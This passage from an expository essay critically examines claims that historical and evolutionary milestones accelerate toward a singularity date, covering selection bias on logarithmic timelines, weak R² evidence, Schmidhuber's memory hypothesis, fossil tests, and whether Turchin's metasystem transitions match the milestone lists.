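Korotayev replies that a similar positive feedback drives both processes. In human history, a larger population contains more inventors, whose inventions allow the population to grow faster. The growth rate per person therefore rises in proportion to the population, which produces a hyperbola. Korotayev and the biologist Alexander Markov fitted a similar curve to the number of fossil genera. They attribute it to a feedback in which greater diversity makes ecological communities more complex, which favours further diversity.

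Fomin's work connects the population feedback to the milestones. According to Korotayev, Fomin found that world population grew about 2.8 times between one milestone and the next in human history, which is close to the factor by which the intervals shrank. If each milestone multiplies the population N by the shrink factor α, then N = kα^n, where k is a constant, and n is a logarithm of population. A hyperbola for population then leads directly to the hyperbola for milestones:

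dn/dt = (1/ln α)/(t* − t)

This is the best evidence that the count of milestones reflects something outside the lists. But it applies only to the human part of the series, and hyperbolas can fit very different population histories. Tsirel invented histories in which industrialization grew out of classical antiquity, began in Song China, or came only in the third millennium, in Japan or China. He moved the modern population boom to a different date in each. Hyperbolas fitted these imaginary populations at least as well as the real one, so a good fit does not show that the boom had to come when it did.

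The biological feedback also involves different quantities from the human one and works at a different speed. Their resemblance may explain why both processes accelerate, but not why they would converge on the same year.

World population has also since stopped growing hyperbolically. The formula Korotayev uses gives 3.8 billion people for 1970, close to the actual 3.7 billion, but 31 billion for 2020, when the actual figure was under 8 billion. If the rate of milestones is proportional to population, as Fomin's result implies, that rate should now be rising by less than 1 percent a year.

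## Whether the pattern lies in history or in the choice of events

Modis and Panov worked from different sources, yet the intervals between events in both lists shrink by a factor of two to three at each step. History may really have sped up in this regular way, or the pattern may be a selection artefact, produced by how people choose events. The second possibility is the most serious objection to the curve, because it would explain both the curve's shape and the nearness of the singularity date without any law of history.

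### Even spacing on a logarithmic timeline

On an ordinary timeline 10 metres long, with the origin of life at one end and the present at the other, all of recorded history takes up about a hundredth of a millimetre. Anyone who wants to show both needs a logarithmic timeline, which gives the same length to each tenfold step back from today. The stretch from 10 to 100 years ago is then as long as the stretch from 100 million to a billion years ago. Suppose someone spreads events evenly along such a line, with two to each tenfold step:

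| Years before today | Years to the next event | Distance from today ÷ interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 700 | 1.43 |
| 300 | 200 | 1.50 |
| 100 | 70 | 1.43 |
| 30 | 20 | 1.50 |
| 10 | none yet | no value |

The events come faster and faster, while the ratio in the last column stays near 1.45. Their rate is therefore about 1.45 divided by the number of years before today, so it follows a hyperbola and becomes infinite today.

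The same holds for any even spacing. If an event happened x years ago and each event is r times closer to today than the one before, the next event happened x/r years ago. The rate then follows as it did for Panov's series:

rate = r/(r − 1) × 1/x

Here r replaces the shrink factor α, and today replaces the singularity date. But nothing in the formula is specific to history, so it would work equally well for a list of earthquakes or family anecdotes.

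A blog post, *Special Present fallacy explains accelerating paradigms shifts* (2006), applied this argument to Modis's data a few months after Kurzweil's book appeared. It assumes only that list makers want to cover a very long period and include recent events that matter to their readers. The post suggests that someone living in 1600 would have listed as many earth-shattering events for the preceding century as people now list for the twentieth. People today would probably reduce that century to "the Reformation".

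Even spacing also explains the size of the shrink factor. Panov's average factor is 2.65 because his 19 steps cover the range from 4 billion years to a few decades. The Modis–Kurzweil list has 26 steps, so its factor is only 2.1. With 100 milestones over the same period, Panov's factor would have been about 1.2. The two lists have similar factors largely because their compilers had similar ideas about how long such a list should be.

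Modis's method builds a logarithmic scale into his list. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Modis (2012) explains that he sorted 302 milestones from his sources into a histogram with logarithmic time buckets, which get longer further back in time. He used the peaks of the clusters as his final milestones. His milestone of 50 years ago therefore covers less than twenty years, from the Second World War to Sputnik. The Renaissance milestone covers well over a century, from the printing press to the scientific method, and the Cambrian one covers about 200 million years, from the first vertebrates to the first reptiles. Had he grouped recent events as coarsely as those of the Renaissance, everything from the steam engine to the internet would have made one or two milestones. Modis notes that the clusters suggested the buckets, so some of the peaks may reflect real agreement among his sources,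 but the width of the groups clearly depends on their distance from the present.

*Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto, 2024) plots both lists in years before 2020 instead of years before a fitted singularity date. The rates still follow straight lines with a slope of −1 on logarithmic scales, and the number of milestones grows logarithmically, as it would if the milestones were evenly spaced on a logarithmic timeline.

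Bellina and colleagues, however, attribute the pattern to a real process. In their model, new milestones arise from combinations of earlier ones, so each milestone multiplies the rate of further milestones by a constant, 1.67 for the Modis–Kurzweil list and 1.84 for Panov's. This also produces a hyperbola. But they allowed every possible combination because they knew of no specific mechanism, and they chose the constants to fit the lists. The model shows that a real process could generate the curve, but it isn't evidence that one did. They also warn that the infinity comes from treating separate events as a smooth curve. When the model advances in separate time steps, the number of milestones is finite at every date.

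### Why an R² near 0.999 is weak evidence

R² values as high as Korotayev's, about 0.999, are easy to get for two reasons. The first, as Tsirel showed with invented lists, is the enormous range of the data. The second is that both axes are calculated from the same dates. The rate on one axis comes from the interval to the next milestone, and the time left on the other axis includes that interval. For example, about 2 billion years were left when complex cells appeared, and half of that time passed before the first multicellular life. An interval can never be longer than the time left, and it can be far shorter only if two milestones almost coincide, so the points cannot stray far from a line.

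Even 27 events scattered at random along a logarithmic timeline as long as the Modis–Kurzweil one should give an R² of about 0.97. Merging events that fall close together, as Modis does, raises R² further. The events in the real lists are more evenly spaced than random events would be, but one would expect that from authors who wanted to leave no period empty.

Korotayev chooses the singularity date that fits best, which barely raises R² but makes the date look like a finding. With the date fixed at 2000, the year from which Modis counts back, R² for the Modis–Kurzweil list is 0.9986, almost the same as for 2029. We can therefore hardly tell from the milestones whether the curve leads to a singularity in 2029 or only to the end of a timeline drawn up in 2000.

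R² also depends heavily on the scale of the axes. The *Special Present fallacy* post plotted Modis's intervals against their distance from the present on linear axes, where a few very long intervals dominate. A straight line through them had an R² of only 0.7. The post's "in-house statistician" considers values below 0.8 weak and values below 0.5 laughable.

Modis himself objects to the way Kurzweil uses R². In *The Singularity Myth* (Modis, 2006), he points out that a steep straight line and a nearly flat one are perfectly correlated, so a terrible fit can have a correlation of 1. He prefers chi-square, which weighs each error against the uncertainty of the data. By that measure, an S-curve fits the history of American GDP about three times better than the exponential that Kurzweil had judged good enough from its correlation.

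The example of the two lines does not apply to Korotayev, because his method fits the slope to the data. But his R² shares the other weakness, because it doesn't account for the uncertainty of the milestones. A proper chi-square would need an uncertainty for both the date of each event and the choice of that event, and it is hard to see how anyone could estimate the second.

### Schmidhuber's convergence and the memory of historians

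The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber also found that turning points in history converge on a date, and he explained how this pattern might be an illusion. *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* (Schmidhuber, 2006) takes 2040 as the end point and measures backwards in human lifetimes of 80 years. Each turning point is half as far from 2040 as the one before.

| Lifetimes before 2040 | Approximate date | Developments |
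|---|---|---|
| 512 | 39,000 BC | Modern humans spread from Africa |
| 256 | 18,400 BC | Bow and arrow |
| 128 | 8200 BC | Agriculture, permanent settlements |
| 64 | 3100 BC | Writing, first high civilizations |
| 32 | 500 BC | Greek democracy, science and philosophy |
| 16 | AD 760 | Printing in China, spread of Islamic science |
| 8 | 1400 | Largest Asian empire, Renaissance, Reformation |
| 4 | 1720 | Enlightenment, steam engines |
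| 2 | 1880 | Second industrial revolution |
| 1 | 1960 | Commercial computers, spacecraft |
| ½ | 2000 | Personal computers, World Wide Web |

The next turning points would come in 2020 and 2030. Schmidhuber finds a similar series in the history of computing alone. Mechanical calculators appeared in 1623, Babbage's design for a programmable computer about two centuries later, the theory of computation and the first working computers a century after that, and the World Wide Web after another half-century. This series also converges by about 2040.

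He allows each date an error of "not much more than 10 percent". On a logarithmic scale, bands of 10 percent on either side of the dates cover nearly 30 percent of the timeline, so a historian with several candidates for each period could find an event to fit almost every date. Even so, some of the events fall outside these bands. The Reformation began in 1517, which is 523 years before 2040 rather than the 640 years the pattern gives, an error of 18 percent.

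Schmidhuber, born in 1963, admits that he wanted to witness the convergence, which gave him reason to notice patterns that placed it before about 2040 and to ignore others. He suspects the same of Kurzweil, and the historians Kurzweil cites are all contemporaries who presumably share a bias. He suggests that a historian in 1525 might have noticed that printing reached Europe around 1444, that Columbus reached America 48 years later, and that the Reformation followed after another 24 years. If each interval continued to be half the last, the series would converge in 1540.

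Schmidhuber invented the historian of 1525 and chose the three events to make his point. But his example shows that a short, respectable list of major events can converge on a year in which no singularity occurred.

Schmidhuber suggests that people and societies may give equal amounts of memory to ever longer periods of the past. The time between two and four lifetimes ago would get as much space in the history books as the time between four and eight lifetimes ago, although the second period is twice as long. If the number of remembered events is proportional to the space, the events will be evenly spread on a logarithmic timeline, which produces the hyperbola. Every generation would then see history accelerate toward its own time. Schmidhuber thinks this may be why there have always been prophets who say that the end is near.

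Only the equal-space memory rule fits the milestone lists. Schmidhuber mentions a similar rule under which the memory given to everything older than n years is proportional to 1/n. Under that rule, the density of remembered events would fall to a quarter each time their age doubled, and the exponent of the fitted curve would be about 2. The actual exponents are very close to 1. Schmidhuber offers the equal-space rule as a possibility and does not test it on people or on history books.

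### Why the singularity always looks near

In 2005, the blogger Kevin Drum raised a simpler challenge to Kurzweil's chart of milestones in *The Singularity*, published in Washington Monthly. He noticed that the chart stopped about 30 years before he wrote. When he extended its straight line to the previous month, he found that major inventions should by then have been arriving about a week apart. Drum largely agreed with Kurzweil and accepted the forecast of intelligent machines, but he asked what had gone wrong with the chart.

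Because the horizontal axis shows time before the present on a logarithmic scale, the line means that each interval between events is a roughly fixed fraction of its distance from today. One month before today, that fraction is a week or two. The line would give the same result whichever month the chart maker chose as the present.

The American writer Kevin Kelly developed this point in *The Singularity Is Always Near*, published in The Technium. He argues that if Benjamin Franklin had drawn the chart in 1800, it would have shown a singularity in 1800. (Franklin died in 1790, but the argument doesn't depend on who drew the chart.) Someone who drew it when cities or radio first appeared would also have concluded that the singularity was near. Kelly adds that an exponential curve on ordinary axes looks almost vertical at its right-hand edge, wherever that edge is. He reproduces drawings by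 Philip Winston in which the curve continues for another ten years and the part that used to look vertical now looks flat.

Kurzweil replies to both critics that nobody may extend the line. In his reply to Drum, he wrote that a chart with a logarithmic time axis cannot extend into the future and shows only that change has accelerated in the past. In his *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'* (Kurzweil, 2006), he called Drum's extension "utterly invalid". A forecast should put time on an ordinary axis, as he did in a separate chart of how quickly people adopted the telephone, television and other inventions. Even then, one has to show that the trend will not reach a limit.

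The reply lets Kurzweil keep his forecast of 2045, which is based on the price of computing, but he can no longer use the milestone chart to predict dates. The reply also does not answer the objection about selection. If list makers spread their events evenly on a logarithmic timeline, the chart would look the same whether or not change had accelerated. It therefore cannot show that change accelerated in the past, which is what Kurzweil still uses it for.

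Kelly's argument is less conclusive against Korotayev, whose horizontal axis shows time before a fixed date rather than before the present. If someone in 1800 had used Modis's milestones up to the industrial revolution, the last interval would have been the 314 years from the Renaissance milestone to 1775. With a shrink factor of 2.1, the intervals after 1775 would add up to about 285 years, which puts the singularity in about 2060. The singularity would look near at every date only if each generation chose a new list with more entries for its own recent past, as Schmidhuber's imaginary historian did. The dispute is therefore about which events earlier generations would have chosen.

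### The replies from Modis and Korotayev

Modis raised the objection against his own data before he tried to answer it. In an "afterthought" to his 2012 chapter, he wondered whether there might be no large-scale acceleration. He wrote that fewer events stand out in collective memory the further back one looks, and that this "by itself would suffice to explain the exponential pattern of our milestones". He later recalled keeping the passage despite the "vehement objections" of the book's editor.

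By 2025 Modis was more confident. He argues that a handful of the most important milestones should still be known even after 700,000 years. His forecasts also depend mainly on the six most recent milestones, from the Renaissance to artificial intelligence, and he thinks it unlikely that people have forgotten anything that important in such a short period. He does not expect to have missed a recent milestone either, because people recognized the importance of the internet and AI at once and foresaw that of nuclear energy.

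The first claim may be true, but the list cannot support it, because a forgotten milestone would not be on it. The claim about the last six is stronger, since historians know the past 500 years well. But even historians who forgot nothing would create the bias if they combined old events into broad milestones and kept recent ones separate. Modis counts the printing press, the discovery of the New World and the scientific method as one milestone, whereas Schmidhuber's historian of 1525 counts printing and the discovery of America as two.

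Relying on six milestones also leaves Modis with little data, since he fits a curve with three adjustable constants to only five intervals. He says that ignoring several of the earlier milestones would hardly change the fit. His forecast therefore depends little on the choice of those milestones, but the long history before the Renaissance also adds little support to it.

His point about recent milestones responds to the worry that a list compiled today includes too few recent events, but the objection is that it includes too many. People can recognize immediately that an event is important and still overrate it. Panov's last milestone, the collapse of the communist bloc in 1991, felt momentous at the time, but historians a thousand years from now probably will not rank it with the invention of agriculture.

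Korotayev relies on the independence of the two lists. Modis and Panov shared no sources, which rules out copying but not a common bias. Both men wrote around 2000, wanted a list that ran from the distant past to their own time, and aimed for a few dozen events at most. This shared point of view could have led them to the same error independently.

Although they read different books, they also shared the conventional divisions of the past, because Russian and American textbooks use much the same periods. Sixteen of Panov's 20 milestones are named after a geological period, an archaeological age or culture, or a standard division of history, from the Neoproterozoic through the Upper Palaeolithic to the Middle Ages. Scholars made the more recent periods shorter, partly because more evidence survives from them.

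The data in Modis's list are less independent than they may appear. In his 2006 review, he admits that two of his fourteen data sets were not independent. One came without dates, which he supplied himself, and the other consisted of his own guesses. The other twelve sets strongly influenced both. Kurzweil then added a set that averaged thirteen of the others, and claimed fifteen independent sources.

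Modis's 2025 version drew on 128 candidate events. ChatGPT supplied 25, which Modis checked and edited, and he and a colleague supplied another 25. Four scientists each suggested one or two additions after seeing the list, and Modis took their silence about the rest as approval. People who see a list with its dates are likely to add whatever seems to be missing, which tends to preserve the spacing between events. A language model is no more independent, since it learned which events matter from what people have written.

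Korotayev also cites world population, which followed a curve of the same form. Bellina and colleagues object that the population hyperbola describes a total, while the milestone hyperbola describes only a rate. Fomin found that population grew by a similar factor between successive milestones, which would reconcile the two curves for human history. The link to population answers the selection objection better than the second list does, because nobody chose the population figures to make a good story. The *Special Present fallacy* post accepts a version of this link. Its author had argued earlier that breakthroughs over the last two thousand years may simply have kept pace with the number of people, and suspects that population growth and selection both contributed.

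### What would tell the two explanations apart

The two explanations lead to different predictions about old lists of milestones. If the acceleration is in history, a list compiled in 1700 or 1850 should give roughly the same singularity date as a modern one, though less precisely. If it comes from memory, the date should always fall shortly after the list was written. Universal histories and encyclopedias from earlier centuries would be suitable sources, provided the researcher fixed the rule for extracting milestones before looking at the dates.

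Henry Adams's two calculations from 1909 are a small sample, and they support different explanations. One gave a date only 12 years ahead, as the memory explanation predicts, and the other gave 2025, as Korotayev's curve would require.

When Modis added AI to his old list about 25 years after compiling it, the change delayed the best-fit date by almost twenty years. This would be expected if the date depended on when people drew up their lists, but it is only one revision and rests on a single judgement about recent history.

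Another test would be to select events by having judges rate the importance of many developments from descriptions that left out when they happened and how long they took. Researchers would have to pick the candidates from every period by the same rule, since a pool with more modern inventions than ancient ones would build in the acceleration. Experts would recognize many of the events, so the ratings would not be completely blind, but judges could at least apply one standard of importance to old and new events.

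The closest existing test uses fossils. Jean Chaline, a French palaeontologist, and his colleagues dated major events in the evolution of separate groups of animals. If the acceleration were only an effect of looking back from today, the events in every group should converge on today. According to the physicist Didier Sornette's summary in *Discrete scale invariance and complex dimensions*, each interval is shorter than the last by a factor of about 1.7, but the series converge at different times. The series for North American horses converges roughly on the present, which fits their extinction there ten thousand years ago. The primate series converges about 2 million years in the future, and the rodent series between 10 and 60 million years in the future. According to *Scale relativity and fractal space-time* (2008), the evolution of echinoderms, the group that includes starfish and sea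 urchins, slows down instead.

The echinoderms and rodents are hard to explain as an illusion of perspective. The primates are less persuasive, since an error of 2 million years is small for a series that spans tens of millions. Sornette's main concern is whether the researchers chose the dates of the major events independently of the mathematical analysis. If they did not, the high statistical significance of the results means little.

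In *The Evolution and Development of the Universe* (2009), Chaline rejects this "perspective" bias as an explanation for the acceleration. Missing fossils could make early evolution look slower than it was, but the gaps between events shrink from billions of years to millions, and the number of missing events needed to explain that seems unreasonably large. Chaline also proposes a check against bias in the choice of events. If the acceleration is real, the date of convergence should not depend on how important an event must be to count.

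The check would catch some errors, but it would miss a pattern created by choosing events that are evenly spaced on a logarithmic timeline. In the earlier example, dropping the events of 300 and 30 years ago leaves those of 1,000, 100 and 10 years ago, which still converge on today.

Even if the fossil results are right, they do not support predictions of a singularity in this century. They would show that acceleration can be real within a group of animals, but also that the dates for different groups are millions of years apart. The date for primates, which would be the relevant one for humans, is 2 million years away.

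Records made at the time of the events avoid the problem of memory. Bellina and colleagues analysed American patents, which officials recorded as they granted them. The number of patents rose very rapidly until about 1860 and has grown exponentially since, while the number of distinct technology codes, which classify what the patents cover, grew linearly until 1980. A patent marks a much smaller change than a milestone does, and patent law affects how many people apply. But patents are the best available record of invention as it happened, and in that record the acceleration since the mid-nineteenth century is real and has no singularity date.

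## What the theory of metasystem transitions says and leaves out

Even if history has accelerated, fitting a curve to it does not explain why. Potapov takes his explanation from the theory of metasystem transitions, which the Soviet physicist and computer scientist Valentin Turchin set out in *The Phenomenon of Science* (1977). Turchin wanted to trace the evolution of control, from the first cells that could move to modern science. He did not work from a list of milestones or calculate a date for a singularity.

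### How a new level of control appears

Turchin based the theory on cybernetics, the study of control and communication in organisms and machines. In the chapter *On the Path Toward the Human Being*, he reasons that at each stage of evolution an organism has one part at the top that controls the rest. The next stage begins when evolution makes many slightly varied copies of such systems and joins them into a larger whole. Trial and error then produces a new part that controls the copies. The larger whole is a metasystem, and its appearance is a metasystem transition.

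Multicellular life is the easiest example to picture. A single cell can live on its own, but in an animal's body millions of cells live together under the control of hormones and nerves. The cells also specialize. A muscle cell does one job well but has lost abilities it would need to survive alone.

Turchin and the systems scientist Cliff Joslyn later reduced the idea to a formula in *The Metasystem Transition*, a page of the Principia Cybernetica Web:

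control of A = A′

Here A is the highest activity in the old system, and A′ is the new activity of controlling it. The formula lets us identify a transition without knowing how the system works inside. For example, the highest activity of a mechanical calculator is arithmetic. A stored-program computer adds a level because its program determines which arithmetic to do. The programming language Fortran added another because a translator produces the program from what the user writes.

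### From movement to culture

Turchin applied the formula six times to get from the chemical beginnings of life to human society.

| What comes under control | What controls it | New activity |
|---|---|---|
| Position of the cell's parts | Membranes, cilia and flagella | Movement |
| Movement | Parts that react to the surroundings | Irritability |
| Irritability | A nerve net between the senses and the muscles | Complex reflex |
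| Reflexes | Connections that change with experience | Association |
| Association | A brain mechanism that can link any two ideas | Thought |
| Thought | Society, mainly through language | Culture |

The early steps have simple advantages, which Turchin describes in *The Initial Stages of Evolution*. The first animals absorbed food through their surfaces, so even random movement brought them more of it. Plants gained little from moving, because the light they absorb depends on their surface area. Irritability made movement depend on the surroundings, so an animal could head for the places with the most food. The freshwater hydra, a relative of the jellyfish, shows irritability when it squeezes itself into a tiny ball after someone pricks it with a needle, according to Principia Cybernetica Web's *Irritability*.

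Turchin equates this direct response with the simple reflex. Potapov's version of the table moves the simple reflex up to the nerve net, but the order of the stages is the same. Once a nerve net stands between the senses and the muscles, the response can also depend on the animal's internal state. The same smell might start a hunt in a hungry animal and have no effect on one that has just eaten. The connections are still fixed for life, though, so the animal can't learn from experience. Association removes this limit. When a whistle regularly accompanies food, a dog learns to salivate at the whistle alone.

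A dog can link only things that its surroundings present together, while a person can link anything. In Turchin's example, a dog knows that a bench can move and will jump over a fence from a bench that already stands beside it, but it will not drag the bench there unless someone teaches it to. A person who needs to drive a nail and has no hammer can look around the room and use a bronze bust of Napoleon instead.

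Turchin also describes the difference as a search problem. Suppose situation A can lead to B, C or D, D can lead to I, and I can lead to the goal, Z. An animal may know every step and still get stuck at A because it has no stored link from A to Z. A person imagines chains of steps until one, A to D to I to Z, reaches the goal. Turchin admits that apes can do some of this, since they stack boxes to reach food. He calls his whole account of thinking a hypothesis.

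Culture, the last step, shapes individual thinking through shared language and knowledge. It also lets evolution work through ideas, which a person can test in an afternoon, whereas natural selection needs many generations to test a variation. Turchin therefore expects evolution to have sped up enormously when human society appeared, but this is a reason to expect one large jump in speed, not a steady series of them.

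The sequence leaves out multicellular life, even though Turchin and Joslyn call it the classic example of a metasystem transition. Turchin explains that joining cells changed the structure of organisms without adding a new kind of activity, since single cells already showed irritability. He also leaves out ant colonies. A colony is a metasystem in relation to its ants, but he considers it a dead end because ants exchange too little information for joining them to make anything new possible. The list therefore depends on whether one looks at structure or activity, and on a judgement about which transitions led to something new.

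### Why the controlled level multiplies

Turchin's most specific claim about growth is his law of branching growth of the penultimate level, which is the level just below the new controller. He argues that the controller appears while the systems at that level are still few, and that they then multiply because the controller has made larger numbers useful.

The reason is partly combinatorial. Trial and error can find a working arrangement of a few parts, but a large number of parts has too many possible arrangements to search this way. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Branching Growth of the Penultimate Level* gives the genetic code as an example. Once evolution had produced a way to specify proteins with sequences of four kinds of chemical unit, the nucleotides, the sequences grew to many thousands of units. Turchin's own example is the human brain. When our ancestors gained control over their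 associations, it became worthwhile to store more of them, and he believes this is why the human cerebral cortex is so much larger than an orangutan's.

More parts also make better control worth having, so the two kinds of growth reinforce each other. Change therefore speeds up after the transition, then slows as the system approaches a new equilibrium. Growth at each level roughly follows an S-curve, but the law does not determine how high the curve goes or how soon the next one starts.

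Turchin saw a spurt of this kind in the science of his time. He reported that the number of scientific articles was doubling every 12 to 15 years, and the number of scientists in the United States every 10 years. But he expected the share of people working in science to level off, probably at no more than 25 percent, much as the brain is only a small part of the body.

The law also makes transitions hard to date. The controller comes first, but its effects become obvious only after the level below has multiplied. In the chapter *From Step to Step*, Turchin treats the smelting of metals as a transition from using materials to producing them. He concedes that, strictly speaking, tanning and pottery began this transition earlier, but he chooses metals because they made its advantages indisputable. This leaves a lot of freedom in dating transitions, which matters because the singularity date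 the curve predicts depends on its last few intervals.

He does offer one reason why transitions might follow each other quickly, using the example of a child at the foot of a giant staircase. For years the child can't climb even the first step, but once it can climb one, it can climb them all. In the same way, people who had learned to make a tool for shaping wood or stone could make a tool for making that tool, and so on up to modern industry. This "stairway effect" explains why a long standstill can end in a run of transitions, but it does not imply that each step takes less time than the one before, let alone by a constant factor.

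### Transitions as constraints on variation

The Belgian systems theorist Francis Heylighen tried to make the idea of control more precise in a 1995 paper. According to his abstract in *Scientific Publications Francis Heylighen*, a system is a constraint on variety, meaning it allows only some of the states its parts could otherwise be in. A metasystem consists of "constrained variations of constrained variety".

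Learning, for example, is a constrained variation of a constraint. The original constraint is a reflex, which allows only one of all the movements an animal could make in response to a pinprick. Learning lets the reflex vary, so that a new stimulus can come to trigger it. This variation is also constrained, because the animal learns only connections that its experience supports.

The definition also covers cases in which no organ or person is in charge. The Principia Cybernetica Web applies it to sexual reproduction. Offspring always differ genetically from their parents, so no individual really reproduces itself. The species persists, with a more or less stable pool of genes that its members can recombine. Genes vary from one generation to the next, but only within that pool. This makes Heylighen's definition more general, but it weakens the meaning of "control", since a species does not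 direct its members as a brain directs muscles.

Heylighen regards transitions as phases of faster change within a continuous evolution toward greater variety. This view fits Turchin's law of growth, and it makes counting transitions less natural, because a phase has no exact date and may merge with the next.

### The major transitions in evolution

The biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry drew up the best-known list of evolutionary transitions independently of Turchin's school. In *The major evolutionary transitions* (1995), they define these mainly as changes in how living things store and transmit information. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* describes a second feature of many transitions, which is that things that could once reproduce independently can afterwards do so only as parts of a larger unit. The complex cell, for example,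 most likely began as a union of two microbes that had previously lived on their own, a bacterium and a host from another group, the archaea.

*Early evolution without a tree of life* gives all eight transitions on the 1995 list. The table compares them with the transitions that Turchin and Heylighen recognize.

| Step | Turchin | Heylighen | Maynard Smith and Szathmáry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin of life and the genetic system | Starting point | One transition | Three transitions |
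| Complex cells | No | No | Yes |
| Sexual reproduction | No | Yes | Yes |
| Multicellular life | Change of structure only | Yes | Yes |
| Animal colonies | Blind alley | No | Yes |
| Movement, reflexes and learning | Four transitions | Yes | No |
| Thought | Yes | Yes | No |
| Human society | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In all three lists, independent units join to form larger ones, and human society comes last. The lists differ most over the nervous system, which accounts for much of Turchin's sequence but is absent from the biologists' list because a brain that learns does not change how an animal passes on its genes. Turchin says little about heredity.

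Szathmáry also revised the biologists' list in 2015, reducing it to seven transitions, according to *Viruses and mobile elements as drivers of evolutionary transitions*. *The Major Transitions in Evolution*, an encyclopedia article on the 1995 book, reports that he no longer counted sex as a major transition but added the origin of plastids, the parts of plant cells that carry out photosynthesis. Critics had complained that the original list lacked a common principle. Human society, for instance, does not clearly qualify as a larger unit, because people can still have children without belonging to a society the way a liver cell belongs to a body.

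The two schools also disagree about whether evolution has a direction. Turchin takes it as a basic law that living matter becomes more complex. Szathmáry and Maynard Smith see no theoretical reason to expect lineages to become more complex over time, and no evidence that they generally do. Some lineages have passed through a few rare transitions, while bacteria have remained bacteria for billions of years. If the biologists are right, past transitions don't guarantee another one.

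The transitions on their list do not become more frequent toward the present the way events on the milestone lists do. Half of the eight belong to early evolution, and only one, human society, falls within the last few million years. Counting changes in heredity instead of memorable events therefore removes most of the recent clustering, although eight transitions are too few to establish any pattern.

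### Potapov's two regularities

Turchin's theory has no timeline, as Potapov acknowledges in *Technological Singularity*. He supplies one from the milestone lists, relying on the fifteen that Kurzweil had collected. They suggest to him that metasystem transitions follow two regular patterns:

- Systems at a given level of control grow exponentially in capacity or complexity, at least until the next transition.
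- From one transition to the next, the wait becomes shorter by a constant factor and the growth rate rises by a constant factor.

He defines the singularity as the point at which these patterns cease to exist.

The first pattern is close to Turchin's law, except that Turchin and his colleagues expect the growth to slow down as well. The second is new, and its consequences depend on two numbers that Potapov does not give. If the first level lasts 100 years and complexity doubles every 10 years, it doubles ten times. If each new level then halves the wait and doubles the growth rate, the second level lasts 50 years and complexity doubles every 5 years, again ten times. Every later level adds ten more doublings in half the time of the level before, so complexity becomes infinite after 200 years.

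If the wait still halves but the growth rate rises by a factor of only 1.5, the levels have 10 doublings, then 7.5, then about 5.6, and so on, for a total of 40. Infinitely many transitions still fit into 200 years, but complexity ends up only about a trillion times higher than it started. Potapov's patterns therefore produce infinite complexity only if the growth rate rises at least as fast as the wait shrinks. This doesn't hurt his position, since he rejects infinite growth anyway, but it shows that the date when the series ends doesn't determine how complex the world would be by then.

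As evidence, Potapov says that the number of neurons in nervous systems and the number of transistors in computers have both grown exponentially, and that transistors have doubled much faster. But neuron numbers have not risen steadily. Even if they had, two growth rates give only one ratio, and checking whether a factor is constant requires at least two. Transistors also do not clearly form a new level, because Turchin's sequence treats computers as part of culture, which already includes the machines that people build.

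The second pattern therefore rests almost entirely on Kurzweil's lists, whose compilers were looking for important events, not for new levels of control.

### Are the milestones metasystem transitions?

Potapov's second pattern describes metasystem transitions only if the milestones are metasystem transitions. One can check this by asking, for each entry in the two main lists, what came under control and what controlled it. The table gives one way of sorting the entries.

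| Kind of entry | Modis–Kurzweil list | Panov's list |
|---|---|---|
| A level recognized by Turchin or the biologists | 5: origin of life, complex cells and sex, multicellular life, first stone tools, rock art | 4: origin of life, complex cells, first stone tools, Upper Palaeolithic |
| New control within society or technology | 7: agriculture, writing and empires, Greek city-states, Renaissance science, steam engine, transistor, internet | 7: agriculture, first cities, Iron Age, printing, steam and electricity, information revolution, global networks |
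| No clear new level | 15: Milky Way, Cambrian explosion, first mammals, flowering plants, first primates, six stages in the evolution of apes and humans, two uses of fire, fall of Rome, modern physics | 9: Cambrian explosion, rise of reptiles, rise of mammals, first apes, first hominids, three stone-tool cultures, start of the Middle Ages |

Some entries could go in other rows. The Cambrian explosion may have included the first animals that learned by association, though Modis's milestone also includes the first land plants and reptiles. Stone tools belong in the top row because Turchin considers toolmaking an early sign of thought. Rock art represents culture there because he holds that human evolution has been cultural rather than biological since about 40,000 years ago.

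Other events clearly add no new level of control. Flowering plants reproduce in a new way, but nothing new controls them, and the orangutan is another species of ape. The fall of Rome removed a level of control over the provinces. It could qualify as a transition on the Modis–Kurzweil list only because Modis put it in the same milestone as the invention of zero and decimals. Panov's 1991 milestone has the same problem. The collapse of the communist bloc ended a system of control over several states, so only the global information networks in the same entry can count as a new level.

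The top row of the Modis–Kurzweil list alone gives dates of 4 billion, 2 billion, 1 billion, about 2.2 million and about 36,000 years ago. The intervals between them are 2 billion years, 1 billion, just under 1 billion and about 2.2 million. The first is twice as long as the second, the second is almost the same as the third, and the third is more than 400 times as long as the fourth. The levels arrive faster in the end, but the intervals no longer shrink by the nearly constant factor that a singularity date requires.

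Conversely, neither list has a separate entry for two of Turchin's six transitions, the first nervous system and the first animals able to learn. Adding them makes the spacing even less regular. Nerve nets appeared perhaps 600 million years ago and learning by association perhaps 500 million years ago, while thought in Turchin's sense is at most a few million years old. These dates are rough, but on any plausible version of them, the gap between learning and thought was several times longer than the gap between nerve nets and learning, whereas Potapov's second pattern requires it to be shorter.

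A defender of the pattern could also include the middle row. Turchin would accept much of it, since he counts agriculture, metals, engines and automation as metasystem transitions. With these included, the events again cluster toward the present, but this requires a looser definition of a metasystem transition. Wild wheat was never the highest level of control over anything, so a farmer who controls it does not add a level of control above an earlier one.

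The looser definition also admits far more transitions than the lists contain. Turchin counts the first composite tools, such as a spear with a stone point, and he and Joslyn count the formation of an army from conscripts. Reducing these to a list of 20 or 27 requires a rule about how large a transition has to be. Turchin remarks that a transition at a low level of a system may have little effect on the whole, but he offers no way to measure that effect. The choice of entries then depends again on what the compiler finds important.

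At one point Turchin goes further and suggests that every qualitative change results from a metasystem transition at some level of the system. Even flowering plants would then qualify, through some change in how their parts develop. But if every listed event qualifies, the theory cannot explain why the events on a particular list are spaced as they are.

A better defence is that milestones can be results of transitions rather than transitions themselves. One transition might lead to many milestones as the controlled level multiplies. The Cambrian explosion, for example, would be a late result of control over cells. The number of milestones would then still reflect the growth of control. This is plausible, and close to what Turchin's law predicts, but turning it into a timeline would require knowing how many milestones each transition produces and after what delay. Nobody has supplied those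 figures, so the curve is not a record of metasystem transitions, and the theory does not provide a cause that would make the curve continue its trend.

### The next level

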